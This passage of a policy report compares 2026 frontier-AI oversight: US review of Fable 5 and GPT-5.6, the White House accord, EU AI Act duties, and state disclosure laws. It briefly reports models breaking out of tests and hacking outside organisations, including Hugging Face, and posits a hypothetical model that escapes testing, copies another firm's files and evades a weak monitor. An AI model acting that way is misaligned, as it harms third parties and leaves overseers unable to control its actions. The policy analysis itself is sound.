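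The 2025 rule was more burdensome than the Fable directive in that it would have covered every developer above the threshold. But companies could read it in advance and work out whether it applied to them, whereas Anthropic learned of the controls on its models on a Friday evening.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI finished GPT-5.6. Around 25 June, news outlets reported that the White House had told the company not to release the model publicly yet. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

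Hashim reports that cyber risk was again the concern and that the decision came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. These White House offices coordinate policy but do not issue licences. The government also wanted time to finish building its tests, so OpenAI was waiting partly because the official procedure did not exist yet.

Under the June order, OpenAI and the government would have chosen trusted partners together. For GPT-5.6, Altman said that officials approved each customer. He told the government that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI accepted it. The reports include no formal order requiring this, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

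### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies taking part.

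There is a good reason to classify the tests. If a developer knew the exact questions, it could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the government considers hardest to defend. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the identity of the decision-maker or the way a company can contest a result, none of which would help an attacker.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right made a similar case on 9 September, asking Trump to publish the framework and develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (quoted in Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

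Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports the coalition's argument that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a start-up that expects its next model to be good at finding software flaws can't tell whether it should approach the government. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

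The Partnership on AI recommended in 2021 that a separate group of experts judge the riskiest papers. The government has adopted something close to that for models with strong cyber abilities. The Partnership also wanted research leaders to describe their reviews publicly, but the White House has kept its process private.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House accord took a different approach and is public. It fills one page, and Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

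1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports.

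Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. None of the layers requires a company to show a model to the government or delay a release. A company could follow every part of the accord and still publish a model that its auditor disliked, if the board committee accepted the decision.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, welcomes the flexibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It also suggests that the accord could be enforced, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks a public promise. That would probably be easier with a specific promise than with a general one to have "robust" controls. The institute's main complaint is that the accord leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene, which is what companies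 most needed to know after June.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* is more critical of the accord, arguing that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the six companies would have written rules they already met, while open-weight developers and independent researchers would have to pay for new staff and auditors. This is a fair warning about a future law, but for now the accord costs outsiders nothing because they haven't signed it.

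On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

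The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Although they compete to release models first, they will therefore work together on the standards for auditing them.

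### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Hashim called the delay of GPT-5.6 the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. In late June, two leading American developers needed the government's permission to proceed. Anthropic was legally required to get it, while OpenAI faced an informal requirement but still waited for officials to approve its customers. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

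On this view, the word "voluntary" in the June order means little, and careful companies will treat the 30-day review as a requirement. A developer that declines the review knows that the Commerce Department can shut down its product in an evening. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden told clients to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules and added that the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

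There is also a case that the framework is not a licensing system. Both interventions in June happened before the framework existed, so they are not evidence of how it works. They show that the government will use export law and political pressure, which it could have done without any order. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber abilities, and later that month OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If officials were licensing models, GPT-6 Astra would have been an obvious one to stop. A true licensing system would also make it an offence to release a model without approval, and no such offence exists.

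In June, the US government imposed licensing on AI releases in practice, and for Anthropic in law as well. It was a poor form of licensing, with no published standard, deadline or appeal. The process also seems to have depended on personal relations. Hashim cites reports that the White House found Dario Amodei "too difficult to talk to" and dealt with one of his co-founders instead, and that Trump's opinion of the company improved after he met Amodei at a summit.

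The evidence since August is too thin to show whether the review is voluntary. Astra's release is consistent with a voluntary review, but also with officials having quietly approved the model. The clearest test would be a developer that declined the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no such case is publicly known. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, so the public may not hear of a refusal even if there is one.

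Hashim thinks it is good that the government is acting at all, even without defined standards, because the risks are serious. That is a reasonable defence of improvising for a few weeks in an emergency, but it gets weaker with every month that the standards stay secret.

### What open research stands to lose

Universities have worried about deemed exports for decades, because so many of their scientists are foreign. In 2005 the Commerce Department considered tightening the rules, for example by basing them on a researcher's country of birth instead of current citizenship. Universities objected that this would burden research and drive away foreign researchers, and the department dropped the idea the following year.

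The Fable directive revived that concern in a new form. A hypothetical doctoral student from India, in an American university group that studies how well AI safeguards work, can read any published paper on the subject and help write one, both of which the exemptions protect. She can also download an open-weight model. But on 12 June she would have lost the right to use Fable 5, and her American colleagues would have lost access too, because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. An experiment under way that afternoon would have had to wait almost three weeks, and the model might have behaved differently when it returned.

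Researchers normally establish what a model can do by publishing a test that others can repeat, but outsiders can't repeat a classified test. The June order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but those who don't receive them will have to take the government's word. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal for strengthening the order, warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

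Open-source developers have reason to fear that the rules will leave them out now but apply to them later. A non-profit that publishes weights has no customer list for officials to approve, and it can't suspend access if it receives a letter. The government would have to act before publication to get the kind of control it had over Fable 5. The order's clause on licensing offers some protection, since it covers the publication of models as well as their release.

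None of these measures has stopped a scientific paper from being published. The harm so far has been reduced access to models, mainly for people who depend on hosted ones. That strengthens the scientific case for open weights, though the security risks of publishing them remain.

### What companies asked for, and the bills in Congress

In public, the leading developers had asked for more government involvement than the order provides. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress set out the process in law and made it transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The same month, Google proposed audits of frontier models under government oversight. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The order makes testing voluntary, and the accord that all three companies signed gives the government no role.

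Companies ask for binding rules for commercial reasons as well as safety. One national law can replace many state laws and impose the same costs on competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out rivals. But companies can also have a legitimate shared interest in predictable rules, and after June they had good reason to prefer a statute to a phone call from the White House.

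The bill closest to mandatory testing is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would examine each covered model, and the developer would have to explain how it trained the model, how it checked the model's safety and how it plans to release it. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

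| | June order | September accord | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The company and its external auditor | The NSA |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No set period | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
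| Power over release | None | None outside the company | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

The bill would effectively require developers to get a license, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, an option they lacked in June. The delay would depend on what counts as a "substantial" modification, since each one would require a new review. Full reviews of all four versions of Anthropic's Mythos would have taken 120 to 240 days in total, although the NSA could have done some of this work while the company ran its own tests.

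The FRONTIER Act would leave release decisions closer to where they are now. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July after circulating a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Act addresses risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it covers only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the abandoned 2025 export rule. NTIA warned in 2024 that size-based thresholds go out of date as smaller models improve.

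Trahan has since proposed to let stricter state laws remain in force and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Another Gottheimer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 off government devices. It would not affect what anyone publishes or what private companies download, so it is far milder than the ban that people in Washington discussed in July.

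Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and many had promised action on AI, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that the old Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

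## Laws and codes that require AI developers to publish

By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require developers to publish information about new AI models. Congress had not decided whether officials should test such models. The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

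### What the AI Act leaves to researchers

The Act regulates AI systems and models, so nobody has to file anything before publishing a paper. One of the two research exemptions in Article 2 covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group that trains a model only to study how such models learn has no duties under the Act. If a company later puts the model into a product, the exemption no longer applies.

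The second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train, examine and abandon a model without telling the public. The exemption is less complete for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends.

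In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, and lawyers began to argue about the second exemption. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of them doubt the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on the market. But Article 2 exempts testing without requiring that the test stay contained, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

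### Four duties, and two for open-source models

European Commission's *Article 53* gives the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model:

1. Keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
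4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the fourth requires the developer to publish something, a summary of the training content. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. According to the recital reproduced in the European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and must take account of trade secrets. Developers use the template to list the main datasets and the largest web domains they scraped. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer used its website, but the summary would not contain enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild the dataset.

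Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they let anyone use, change and share the model and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. A licence that permits only non-commercial research, like the one for Meta's first LLaMA, does not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, which makes sense because weights reveal little about the training data.

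The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model has all four duties and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, though the order would achieve little once the weights are public.

### The 2025 code of practice

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

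The transparency chapter provides a form where developers record facts such as the model's size, the computing power and energy used to train it, and where the data came from. They keep the form ready for the AI Office and share parts of it with companies that build on the model. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the form but does not require it. The copyright chapter covers measures such as respecting websites that refuse automated copying and naming a contact for complaints.

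The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework that explains how they assess such risks and at what level they consider them unacceptable. Before putting a model on the market, they write a report covering their test results, their safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases, independent outsiders must also evaluate the model beforehand. Signatories promise not to release a model if its risk is unacceptable.

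Signatories send both documents to the AI Office. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove passages that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each signatory makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so a company that prefers not to publish can make a reasonable case for that. However, most of the large American developers were already publishing long reports on their models before the code existed.

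Signatories also report serious incidents to the authorities, and the deadline depends on the harm. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies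 that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the office.

This second number is the clearest evidence so far of how developers treat a duty to publish. The summary had been compulsory for new models for a year, and publishing it is the easiest of the four duties for an outsider to check, yet dozens of companies apparently ignored the requirement until they could be fined. Some may not have had to comply yet, since the Act gives developers until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

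Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* confirmed that both companies had told them about the break-ins before the incidents became public. The AI Office later found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

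The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), an executive at a data-security company predicts that corrective orders will be more common than large fines in the first year. In late November, campaigners and researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs its own way to check claims about computing power and test results.

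Outsiders have only limited ways to report developers to the AI Office. It has an anonymous channel for people who work with a developer and another for companies that build on the developer's model. Help Net Security explains that the complaints tool for everyone else does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. For example, a novelist who notices that a training summary is missing cannot use the tool to report the developer.

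### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). In 2024 Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by Wiener that would have banned developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and has no such ban.

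The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later retraining. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the following before or at release:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a transparency report with a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.
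- **A large frontier developer** adds summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

Large developers must also publish that framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Fraud against thousands of individuals in separate incidents would not count, however much it cost in total.

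The definition includes a version of marginal risk. A developer can disregard information from a model if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than another foundation model. A company therefore can't call its model harmless merely because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous instructions. This partly addresses a problem Ovadya and Whittlestone described, where each model adds little to the one before.

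"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing would probably count, because Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Releasing a model only to selected users therefore does not exempt a developer from publishing the report.

### Redactions, reports to the state and penalties

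A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to read that text, so a developer's claim that a passage is a trade secret may never be checked. Outside evaluators have had to negotiate the same issue in their contracts with AI companies.

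AI developers send California's Office of Emergency Services some reports that are exempt from public-records requests. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

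SB 53 also protects disclosures by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

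The list of protected disclosures does not include those made to journalists or outside evaluators. A safety engineer who tells an evaluator about a skipped test may therefore have weaker protection than one who tells the attorney general, even though the evaluator is much better placed to understand the problem. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under this clause if it doesn't.

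### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature's original text also prohibited releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but New York, like California, dropped that prohibition and kept the disclosure duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

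The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of California's SB 53, including its thresholds, public reporting requirements and grounds for redaction. It covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

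The RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Large developers must also give a new state office a statement listing their owners and contacts, and help pay for the office's work. The office can write new rules, including further requirements to publish, without waiting for the legislature. This gives New York a way to respond if companies technically comply with the law but reveal very little.

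| | EU (Act and code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, plus revenue over $500 million | 10²⁶, plus revenue over $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Unredacted risk report goes to | AI Office | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

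Illinois followed with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require large developers to have annual independent audits. The audits check whether a developer meets its obligations. The audit requirement and the duty to have a framework begin on 1 January 2028, and some reporting and whistleblower rules start a year earlier (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report critical incidents, as in New York.

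### One invented model under two sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the European code. Its staff use Heron internally for four months before the company offers it as a hosted service in California and the EU. In the second month, Heron escapes from a test and copies files from another firm's server. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $40,000.

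| Stage | What the public sees | What regulators see | What no one outside sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's general safety framework | A notice to the Commission that Heron will pass the threshold | Early test results and training code |
| Internal use | Nothing | A quarterly summary to California of any assessment of catastrophic risk | How staff use Heron, and the full assessment |
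| Break-in | Nothing, unless the company or its victim speaks | Perhaps a report to the AI Office, probably none to California | The full record of what Heron did |
| Release | The transparency report, the training-data summary and perhaps a summary of the European model report | The full model report and, on request, technical documentation | The weights, the complete dataset and most raw test results |

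Whether the company would have to report the break-in depends largely on legal definitions. Because it caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, California would require a report only if Heron had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches appears to apply, but the company could argue that the Act did not yet cover Heron because it was still in testing. The July attack on Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face announced it, and neither law would have guaranteed public disclosure.

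If the company's tests showed that its monitoring program misses 40 percent of Heron's forbidden actions, the company could cut this figure from its Californian report, cite security as the reason and keep the original in its files. The AI Office would receive the figure in the full European report, but Californian voters would have to rely on officials in Brussels to notice it.

If the company decided never to release Heron, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It would still send California quarterly summaries for as long as staff used the model and the company assessed the risk. As companies withhold more of their strongest models from release, these short confidential summaries may become the only regular reports on those models that any American state receives.

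### China reviews projects before they begin

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review have been in force on a trial basis since 1 December 2023. Universities, institutes and companies that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law. Researchers apply to the committee before they start, and it normally decides within 30 days. For AI projects, it considers matters such as privacy, fairness and whether people can control the system.

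Some projects then need a second review by outside experts, which a government department or local authority organises. The official list has seven kinds of project, mostly in biology and medicine. These three are the most relevant to AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
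- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

A project can skip the second review if it already needs a government permit that depends on meeting ethical requirements.

This resembles the early review and separate expert panel that the Partnership on AI recommended in 2021, except that researchers cannot opt out. The second item also reflects a concern that the Partnership did not share, since a chatbot can influence public opinion simply by criticising the government. Institutions register their committees and listed projects with the state, but this does not inform the public. The measures require no separate check before publishing model weights, so a laboratory whose project passed review could still release a model far more capable than its committee expected. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of more detailed rules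 for AI.

### The G7's voluntary reports

The G7 group of wealthy democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima Process. Under the third of the code's 11 actions, the one that deals most directly with publication, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should describe the model's abilities and limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, effects on society such as harmful bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Under other actions, developers should disclose their risk-management policies and share information about incidents.

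These terms cover a wider range of harms than the American state laws, but no one can enforce them. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' answers to a common questionnaire about the code, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers describe each company's general practices, so they help readers compare policies but are of little use for judging whether a particular model is safe.

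### Comparing what governments ask for with what companies reveal

In October 2024 the Partnership on AI compared the documentation that eight official frameworks, including the AI Act and the Hiroshima code, require or recommend for foundation models. It found that the frameworks had much in common but differed greatly in detail, and it urged governments to align their requirements as they filled in the gaps. American states have since aligned theirs by copying one another. The Partnership was partly concerned that developers who have to describe the same test in several formats will spend time on paperwork instead of testing. Common formats would also help outsiders compare models, which is hard when one developer reports a success rate and another reports only a conclusion.

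The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their AI models. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each disclosure. The indicators cover how the company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers ask companies to report on themselves and then check the answers. If a company doesn't cooperate, they search public documents.

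In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 13 companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, followed by Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31) among the best-known developers. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, at 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many of the indicators and some of the companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. Meta and OpenAI did lose many points. Companies were least open about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

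The index gives companies points for disclosing facts, whether or not those facts are reassuring, and gives no credit for withholding something dangerous. IBM's score therefore reflects how much it discloses and does not show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. This edition is most useful as a baseline because it appeared a month before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the AI Office could fine anyone. Later editions may show whether the laws changed what companies publish.

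### What the recommendations wanted and the laws require

In 2021 the Partnership on AI wanted every paper to discuss its downstream consequences. The laws cover only models, and their strictest duties apply only to very large ones. The invented voice-cloning paper, whose method needed 40 hours on one graphics processor, would fall far below the threshold in all of them. Its authors could publish the method, the code and the weights without owing a regulator anything under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The state laws also don't cover most of the harms that conference ethics reviewers discuss, such as discrimination or fake sexual images.

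The Partnership also wanted authors to report how much computing power they had used. Under SB 53, that figure helps determine which developers are covered, but they don't have to include it in their transparency reports. The European code has developers record it for the authorities. Researchers who want to estimate the cost of copying a model therefore still depend on its developer to disclose the figure voluntarily.

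The laws go further than the recommendations on honesty and dissent. The Partnership suggested that managers praise people who identify dangers. California lets those people sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk to the right person. A conference can reject a paper that makes a misleading statement about risk, but California's attorney general can seek $1 million from a large developer that publishes such a statement.

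Disclosure is less helpful for deciding whether to release a model. In California, a framework must describe how the developer weighs its risk assessments before deployment. But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so each company chooses its own thresholds. Because a developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise against precise promises. For example, a company that promises to delay any model whose monitor misses more than 5 percent of attacks can be fined for releasing a model whose monitor misses 6 percent. If it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, it probably couldn't be fined. Illinois's auditors will face the same difficulty from 2028, when they start checking developers against frameworks the developers wrote themselves.
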